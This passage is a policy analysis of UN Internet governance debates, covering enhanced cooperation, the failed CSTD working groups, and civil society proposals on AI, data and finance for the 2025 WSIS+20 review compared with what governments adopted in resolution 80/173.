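Several of the strongest critics also come from the South. In the 2014 interview by Githaiga and colleagues, Anja Kovacs, who directed India's Internet Democracy Project, argued that governments had spent three years trying to monopolise Internet policy, and that a growing number had introduced national policies that undermined users' rights, which damaged their credibility when they asked for more power globally. Joana Varon Ferraz cited an ITU working group on Internet policy as an example of what civil society could expect. Saudi Arabia presented the group as the best model of enhanced cooperation, but it had refused to let civil society take part, even after repeated public requests.

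Defenders of the present arrangements also fear that the network will break up. Varon Ferraz saw governments responding to revelations of mass surveillance with plans to nationalise data centres. APC warns against both fragmentation and centralised control, whether "by public or corporate forces". In *Rebalancing Power*, written for the Global Network Initiative, Legorreta and Anjum (2025) credit multistakeholder governance with keeping the Internet open and interoperable.

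In *Use and Abuse of MSism*, Avri Doria, a veteran of the IGF, reads the Tunis Agenda's definition of Internet governance, including its mention of "respective roles", as a call for participatory democracy. On her reading, no single group, including governments, should dominate. The columnist for APC argues against giving the IGF the power to make decisions, because people would then spend their time negotiating texts, which stifles real debate in many UN meetings. At present participants can speak as individuals and don't have to defend a bloc's position. The columnist also acknowledges that many governments don't bother to send anyone to a forum without that power.

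Singh replied that India had offered other groups a larger formal role than they had in any UN body that makes policy. He challenged critics to name a better example, and said that nobody did. He also accused them of a double standard, because many of the civil society groups that despised India's plan admired the OECD's system for making Internet policy, which in his view gave them a smaller role. On fragmentation, India had itself called for global policies instead of "divergent and fragmented national policies" in the statement that Dushyant Singh read out in 2011.

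The comparison with the OECD is good but doesn't fully answer the objection, because a civil society group might reasonably accept an advisory role among governments that mostly tolerate criticism and refuse the same role elsewhere. Singh also offered no evidence for his "firm belief" that making global Internet policy more democratic would always help democracy within countries. His opponents have not shown that a UN committee would give censors anything they lack. Governments already block websites under their own laws, and the IGF has not stopped them. IT for Change mainly wanted the committee to restrain large American companies, but it is just as unclear whether it could have done so if the United States refused to cooperate.

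### Two working groups and no recommendations

India had also asked for a CSTD working group to prepare its committee. In 2012 the General Assembly requested one with a more open mandate, to recommend how to "fully implement" enhanced cooperation (Major, 2014, *CSTD Working Group on Enhanced Cooperation 3rd Meeting*). Singh was one of its five civil society members, according to IT for Change's *Internet Governance/Advocacy*. The group finished in May 2014 without recommendations. Digital Watch's *CSTD WG on Enhanced Cooperation (WGEC)* (2014) lists "respective roles" among the debates the group left unresolved.

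After the ten-year review, the General Assembly called for a new working group on enhanced cooperation. It had 22 states and 20 members from outside governments, with a Brazilian ambassador, Benedicto Fonseca Filho, as chair, and met five times between September 2016 and January 2018. More of the written proposals mentioned a new UN body than any other idea, but the chair avoided calling this support because the subject was "very divisive", according to a transcript from UNCTAD. Members still disagreed about the nature, objectives and scope of enhanced cooperation, and again made no recommendations, according to UN CSTD's *Report of the Chair of the Working Group on Enhanced Cooperation* (2018).

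Hill (2018), a civil society member, blamed the side that was content with things as they were. In *Comments regarding the Working Group on Enhanced Cooperation (WGEC)*, a personal statement filed under IT for Change's name, he says this side refused to let the report include anything without consensus, although UN groups normally record their disagreements. He adds that much the same side wanted to move Internet issues into trade negotiations, which are far less open than the IGF.

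Hill also points to a joint proposal for a new mechanism, whose file name lists Saudi Arabia, Russia, Pakistan and "SINGH", presumably Parminder Jeet Singh. In 2012 Singh had complained that critics preferred to attack "patently authoritarian proposals" from countries such as Russia rather than answer reasonable ones from India, Brazil and South Africa. A joint text with Russia and Saudi Arabia made it easier for critics to do this. The proposal shows which states were prepared to work for the body he wanted, but not that he shared their views on censorship.

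### The 2025 negotiation

The Global Digital Justice Forum brought the argument into the twenty-year review with its comments of 3 October 2025, *Zero draft of the WSIS+20 Outcome Document*, which list Gurumurthy as the contact. In paragraphs 103 and 104 of the draft, the coalition wanted governments to keep to "respective roles and responsibilities" and to the language of Tunis paragraph 29. In paragraph 108, it asked them to call enhanced cooperation "distinct yet complementary" to the IGF, so that nobody could treat the two as the same. In paragraph 109, it requested a standing agenda item at the CSTD's annual session for governments to discuss Internet policy.

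A yearly agenda item was a much smaller request than a new UN body. The CSTD already reviewed WSIS every year, so governments would not have had to create an institution or agree on its powers. After two failed working groups, the coalition may have thought a regular discussion was the most it could hope for.

The Global Digital Justice Forum also proposed, in paragraph 120, that governments define each group's role separately for each issue. It worried about companies capturing the agenda, and pointed out that the private sector had made up 40 per cent of attendees at a UN conference on development finance that year. To support the proposal, it cited the first NETmundial meeting, in 2014, whose participants had agreed that roles should be interpreted "in a flexible manner" depending on the issue. The coalition's own wording leaves out the flexibility, which was the part people like Doria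 would have valued.

GDRC (2025), a coalition of digital rights organisations, had nearly the opposite worry. It feared that the draft would narrow the IGF's mandate and separate Internet governance from wider digital policy. It wanted to be sure that the IGF could still discuss the new issues, which the GDJF wanted governments to take up at the CSTD.

Paragraph 89 of Rev 2, which UN DESA posted on 3 December, described Internet governance as "global and multistakeholder in nature". Five days later, the Global Digital Justice Forum and IT for Change asked governments to replace it with paragraph 104 of the zero draft. They mainly wanted to restore the word "multilateral", which at the UN means that states deal with one another as equals. They feared that without the word, governments would be giving up something they had agreed in 2005.

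Governments kept the sentence, which is now in paragraph 91 of the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), the text of resolution 80/173. The word "multilateral" does not appear in the section on Internet governance. In paragraph 91, governments also reaffirm that Internet governance should follow the Geneva and Tunis outcomes, "including in relation to enhanced cooperation", so paragraph 29 still applies, but only by reference. In paragraph 92, they mention the second working group without saying that it failed or what should happen next. The section includes no standing CSTD item. It uses "respective roles" three times without defining the roles, so IT for Change and Doria can both keep quoting the phrase.

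The IGF did much better. In paragraph 99, governments made it a permanent UN forum with a secretariat in the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs. They called it the "primary" platform for multistakeholder discussion of Internet governance, including emerging issues, and told it to report to the CSTD every year on its improvements. Its funding is less certain. Governments had specified a mix of core UN funding and voluntary contributions in Rev 2, but in the adopted text they only invited the Secretary-General to propose a way to fund the forum sustainably.

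A late addition to the WSIS+20 outcome document comes closest to what IT for Change had asked for. CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document* reports that some states wanted a governmental segment at the IGF, in some cases as an answer to the demand for enhanced cooperation, while others thought it would weaken the forum's multistakeholder character. As a compromise, governments asked the IGF in paragraph 101 to work on "a dialogue among Governments with the participation of all stakeholders". This gives governments their own dialogue, but inside the forum that the GDJF had wanted to keep distinct from enhanced cooperation. It will also make it easier for states that consider the Tunis promise fulfilled to say so.

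The United States objected even to this at the adoption session, opposing "setting a standard that legitimizes international governance of the Internet", according to Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* (2025). In January 2026, Saudi Arabia and Morocco brought the policy issues from the review to the ITU's working group on Internet policy, as listed in ITU's *Internet-related public policy issues emerging from the WSIS+20 Outcome* (2026). In April, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and others asked the ITU to make that group more effective, according to ITU's *Multicountry contribution* (2026). Varon Ferraz had criticised the same group for shutting out civil society. Singh had welcomed the Rio recommendations of 2011 partly because they proposed a new body that might be more open than the ITU.

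## What did they ask of the WSIS+20 review on AI, and what did governments adopt?

The Global Digital Justice Forum wanted the review to let each country set its own rules for AI, to open companies' models to inspection and to raise public money for computing in poorer countries. Governments accepted none of the new paragraphs it proposed on AI or data. They created a task force on finance, but it was weaker than the one the Forum had asked for.

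### Who spoke, and when

IT for Change began with a submission to the ITU, which fourteen other GDJF members, including APC, endorsed. IT for Change's *Response to ITU Call for Inputs* (2025) calls for governments to update the action lines and tie the review more closely to the Global Digital Compact (GDC), the digital commitments that UN member states adopted in September 2024.

On 9 June 2025, Nandini Chami spoke for IT for Change and the GDJF at a UN consultation. She complained that monopolies from just two countries held the infrastructure and patents behind the new technologies, and asked for a tax on Internet companies to pay for public digital systems in the South. She did not mention AI by name in the published text (IT for Change and Global Digital Justice Forum, 2025).

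Gurumurthy spoke on 8 July in Geneva, at the annual WSIS Forum. ITU's *Centering People and Planet in the WSIS+20 and beyond* (2025) gives the programme of her panel, and Digital Watch's *Centering People and Planet in the WSIS+20 and beyond* (2025) has a transcript. She called the AI arms race "a road downhill" and said the South would need public finance to build its own AI capabilities. She also wanted to borrow two ideas from environmental law: the precautionary principle, under which governments may act against a serious danger before the proof is complete, and the public's right, under the Aarhus Convention, to information and a say in decisions.

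After the panel, the coalition commented on the elements paper, an outline for the zero draft. Global Digital Justice Forum's *WSIS+20 Stakeholder Consultations* contains early versions of most of the proposals that the Forum submitted on 3 October in its detailed comments on the zero draft. Sadhana Sanjay spoke for IT for Change on 14 November, a week after the date on the UN General Assembly's Rev 1. In the text from IT for Change (2025), her four points were public finance, digital literacy, companies' human rights duties and electronic waste, and she did not comment on the AI paragraphs. The coalition and IT for Change commented on Rev 2 on 8 December. Chami, not Gurumurthy, addressed the General Assembly on 17 December, according to IT for Change's *WSIS+20 Overall Review*.

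### Opening the models to inspection

In October the Global Digital Justice Forum proposed a new paragraph 98a, in which governments would affirm that AI governance should include impact assessments, mandatory reporting of serious incidents and remedies for people harmed by AI. It cited UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics for the assessments and the EU AI Act for incident reporting. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of fundamental rights, and the coalition wanted a similar duty worldwide. But it named no global body to receive the reports, as national authorities do under the Act, and a General Assembly resolution could not have obliged companies to report anyway.

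The coalition wanted governments to use paragraph 99 to direct UNESCO to work on disclosure guidelines. Developers would disclose a model's training data, architecture, deployment, computing needs and weights (the numbers it learns in training, which determine its output) so that it could be independently audited. The phrase "transparency and availability of model weights" doesn't make clear whether auditors would examine the weights in confidence or anyone could download them. The difference is large because a company cannot take weights back once people have copied them, and those people can remove the model's safeguards.

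The coalition also wanted paragraph 97 to call on states and others "to refrain from using systems that cannot comply with international human rights law". In Bot Populi's *The road from WSIS to WSIS+20*, IT for Change notes that states had already made such a commitment in two General Assembly resolutions, and that civil society groups had asked them to acknowledge it again.

### Computing, copyright and data

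Paragraph 100 of the zero draft already included a UN research programme on AI for developing countries. The coalition asked for a shared cloud and data infrastructure as well, modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory that member states finance together. It took the comparison from a 2025 report by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. This would let researchers anywhere use equipment that only a few companies and countries can afford. To show the gap, the coalition cited figures of about three data centres per million people in North America and 0.8 in South Asia. The number of data centres is a poor measure of computing power, but the same comments also report that Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold nearly 65 per cent of the cloud market.

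CERN is an imperfect model because members would have to keep replacing AI chips, which become outdated within a few years, and agree on whose projects to run first. In its comments on the environment, the coalition preferred small, local AI to "large, centralized AI models". The two proposals can be compatible, since small models also need computing, but the coalition didn't explain how a central facility would serve a decentralised approach.

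On copyright, the coalition argued that "fair use", the exception that lets people use some protected work without permission, could not stop large companies from appropriating shared knowledge and culture. It suggested a new principle of "fair learning" but did not define it. Its reasons for changing paragraph 97 include payment for creators and a richer public domain for "democratic AI innovation". These aims can conflict, because if every developer must pay for training material, a university in Kenya will struggle to pay sooner than Google will. The coalition did not propose different rules for public-interest developers, which might solve this problem.

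The coalition's new paragraph on data, 94a, would have made "mutuality, solidarity and the sovereign equality of all states" the basis of international data governance. By solidarity, the coalition meant using data where the public benefits most, preventing harm, and sharing companies' profits from data with the public. It also wanted data governance to be "equitable" and "contextually interoperable". The coalition supported interoperability between services, such as being able to read the same file format, because it weakens monopolies. But it feared that making countries' data laws interoperable would lead them to settle on the weakest common standard, covering privacy but not who profits. Gurumurthy had asked for the word "equitable" in July, complaining that the debate about interoperability was too technical.

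### Who would pay

Gurumurthy suggested in July that governments create a working group on finance, perhaps with something like the old Digital Solidarity Fund. The panel's moderator, Anriette Esterhuysen of APC, had served on the finance task force of the Tunis phase. She recalled that the task force wrote a report "but no one wanted to talk about money".

By October the proposal was for a Global Taskforce of member states and experts in public finance and fiscal justice, which would explore "solidarity levies" to pay for digital, data and AI infrastructure in developing countries. The argument for such levies came from the UN Secretary-General, who had proposed a digital development tax on the grounds that companies that had profited from an open Internet for decades should help connect people who were still offline.

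The coalition also wanted governments to mention taxation among the rules that matter for digital services. It cited an estimate that developing countries lost $56 billion in potential tariffs between 2017 and 2020 because of a World Trade Organization moratorium on customs duties for electronic transmissions. This is a rather weak argument for taxing foreign companies, since local buyers would probably have paid part of those tariffs through higher prices. IT for Change makes a better argument in its Bot Populi article. It quotes the Secretary-General's 2025 report on financing AI, which describes returns in the countries with the least developed AI as often "too low to attract adequate private investment". If that is right, better conditions for investors will not be enough.

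### What governments adopted

The UN General Assembly's outcome document has four paragraphs on AI and three on data governance. The table compares these, and some related paragraphs, with what the GDJF had asked for.

| What the GDJF asked for in October 2025 | What governments adopted in resolution 80/173 |
|---|---|
| Digital sovereignty and the right to development as central to AI governance (97a) | Nothing in the AI section; general support for the sovereign equality of states (4) and the right to development (69) |
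| Impact assessments, mandatory reporting of serious AI incidents, and remedies (98a) | No incident reporting; a promise of due diligence, oversight and remedies for digital technologies in general (70) |
| UNESCO guidelines on disclosing training data, architecture and weights (99) | No guidelines; encouragement of partnerships that give access to open models and open training data (85) |
| A shared cloud and data infrastructure (100) | Partnerships to increase access to computing (85); a fellowship for officials and research programmes (86) |
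| A balance between intellectual property and the public domain (97) | Support for legal frameworks that protect intellectual property (49) |
| Solidarity and sovereign equality as the basis of data governance (94a) | "Responsible and interoperable" data governance (81); a note that a CSTD group is discussing "equitable" arrangements (83) |
| Action on "existing concentrations of technological capacity and market power" (12, 58) | Recognition that inclusion "requires efforts to tackle" such concentrations (31) |
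| Attention to AI's use of energy and water, and impact assessments and consultation before companies build data centres (50, 52) | Concern about demand for energy and water (43); no assessments or consultation |
| A global task force on finance, with states and outside experts, to explore levies (75) | An internal UN task force, with no mention of levies (67) |

Governments had already agreed most of paragraph 31, on market power, in the GDC, so it is less of a success for the coalition than it looks. In the GDC, they said that inclusion in the digital economy "requires tackling existing concentrations" of capacity and power, a sentence the coalition quoted in its own comments. In December they required only "efforts to tackle" them, which is slightly weaker. IT for Change calls the new commitment vague. The UN's AI panel and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which governments mention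 in paragraph 87, also come from the GDC.

The evidence of influence is somewhat better for the paragraph on electronic waste. Sanjay objected on 14 November that Rev 1 had dropped this paragraph from the zero draft, and governments restored it in the UN General Assembly's Rev 2. Others may have made the same request. The restored and final versions both omit the Basel Convention, the treaty on hazardous waste.

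The finance task force consists of UN agencies. Under paragraph 67, they are to assess gaps "within existing resources", make concrete recommendations and report to the CSTD in 2027. IT for Change dismissed this as "an attempt to find out what we already know". That is a little harsh, since the task force could still recommend a levy, but governments did not ask it to consider one, and they gave neither states nor outside experts a seat. APC's *Statement to the UN General Assembly WSIS+20 High-Level Meeting* (2025) called for work with the ITU and other agencies on a "truly inclusive" task force that would involve governments, financial institutions and all other groups, which would be closer to the one the GDJF wanted.

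India shared some of this disappointment. According to Digital Watch's transcript of the adoption session, its delegate said the commitments on finance "remain largely procedural and deferred to future assessments". India welcomed the AI fellowship for officials as a possible "game-changer" for the South, but the United States objected to it as "more bureaucracy". The United States also opposed any reference to the GDC or the AI panel, and listed the right to development among "divisive social themes". Since governments were seeking consensus, an AI section based on the right to development had little chance.

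### Would digital sovereignty protect people or governments?

Paragraph 97a was the coalition's most contentious proposal. Digital sovereignty is a state's claim to set its own rules for data, digital services and AI within its jurisdiction. The coalition took the idea from a July 2025 statement by the leaders of BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. The leaders said global AI governance must "operate under national regulatory frameworks and the UN Charter". The Guardian Nigeria's *BRICS leaders seek governance framework for inclusive access to AI* quotes them as "firmly" supporting "the right of all countries to harness the benefits of the digital economy". The GDJF used nearly the same words, but said that countries should do this "while upholding fundamental rights" and make their own rules to protect the rights of "their citizens".

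Weaker countries have good reason to want such a clause. The Global Digital Justice Forum argued that these countries give up control of data in digital trade deals, which companies also use to keep their algorithms closed. A regulator who cannot examine a lending algorithm will struggle to find out whether it discriminates against women, so in such cases a state needs more power over companies to protect people's rights.

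But a government can use the same power against its own people. Police who track dissidents with face recognition may also be acting under a national regulatory framework. At the adoption session, Saudi Arabia insisted on national sovereignty and on each state's right to make rules that suit its cultural and social context. In the same speech, it entered reservations about paragraphs on gender-based violence, a subject on which the GDJF had wanted stronger language. The United States also wanted a model of Internet governance that "preserves sovereignty", so a government's use of the word alone reveals very little about the policies it wants.

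The coalition's other amendments suggest how to reconcile sovereignty with rights. Under 97a, a state could choose its own AI rules, but 97 would bar it from using systems that violate international human rights law, and 98a would give people a remedy. This arrangement is reasonable if governments accept all three paragraphs. On 8 December, however, the Global Digital Justice Forum and IT for Change asked only that the AI section recognize digital sovereignty and the right to development. They asked separately for stronger language on states' human rights duties, but did not repeat the call for states not to use AI that violates human rights law, so governments could have accepted the freedom to set AI rules without that limit.

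The wording also has gaps. "Citizens" leaves out refugees and migrants, on whom governments may well test AI at their borders. The coalition also didn't say where people could complain if their own courts would not hear them. At the July panel, Brazil's ambassador, Guilherme de Aguiar Patriota, called digital sovereignty important but also wanted "individual sovereignty" and perhaps a new universal declaration of human rights for the digital world. APC, a member of the coalition, worried about centralised public control.

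Military AI is missing altogether. Moyo (2025) reported for ITWeb that the BRICS guidelines apply only to non-military uses. The programme for Gurumurthy's panel had listed a global agreement to end the "militarization and weaponization" of AI, but the coalition left this out of its October amendments to the AI section.

### The last speech and the follow-up

Chami made IT for Change's most ambitious requests on 17 December, after the negotiators had finished. In a speech published by IT for Change (2025), she called for an international constitution for AI based on "global democracy", a Global Technology Assessment Mechanism to oversee all kinds of new technology, and levies on technology companies' transactions. The Assembly adopted the outcome document without a vote at the same meeting, according to United Nations' *General Assembly* (2025), so the speech could not have changed it and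 was presumably meant for the next negotiation.

She did not say who would write or enforce the constitution. The constitution would also limit the national freedom the coalition had sought in 97a. The GDJF had also wanted a "unified global public interest approach" to AI standards, policy and regulation in its response to a UN survey on the AI panel, according to IT for Change's summary. Governments could agree on global minimum rules and let each country add its own, but campaigners would need to say what the minimum should cover.

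IT for Change argues in Bot Populi that governments avoided the structural causes of exclusion. It wanted them to set up a dedicated intergovernmental dialogue on how companies produce data and AI across borders, covering workers' rights, the environment and taxation. It also argued that "common but differentiated responsibilities", the principle that all countries share a duty but richer ones should do more, applies to digital technology, and that dominant countries and companies should pay the most. Both India and the Group of 77 and China, the UN's main bloc of developing countries, regretted that the resolution does not mention the principle. IT for Change concedes that a UN close to an "existential crisis" may be in no condition to write new global rules, which makes a constitution for AI harder to imagine.

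Some unresolved issues passed to other UN bodies in 2026. The GDJF had wanted the CSTD to host the Global Dialogue on AI Governance alongside its yearly WSIS review. Governments instead placed the dialogue "on the margins" of existing UN meetings, and asked UN agencies to report to its first session, in 2026, on the AI fellowship and research programmes. The CSTD's working group on data governance, which includes Gurumurthy, took up questions that governments had left out of the resolution, including how to share the benefits of data. The GDJF expected the working group's report during the General Assembly session that opened in September 2026. It wanted the CSTD to carry the recommendations forward each year under a standing agenda item, but governments did not grant one.
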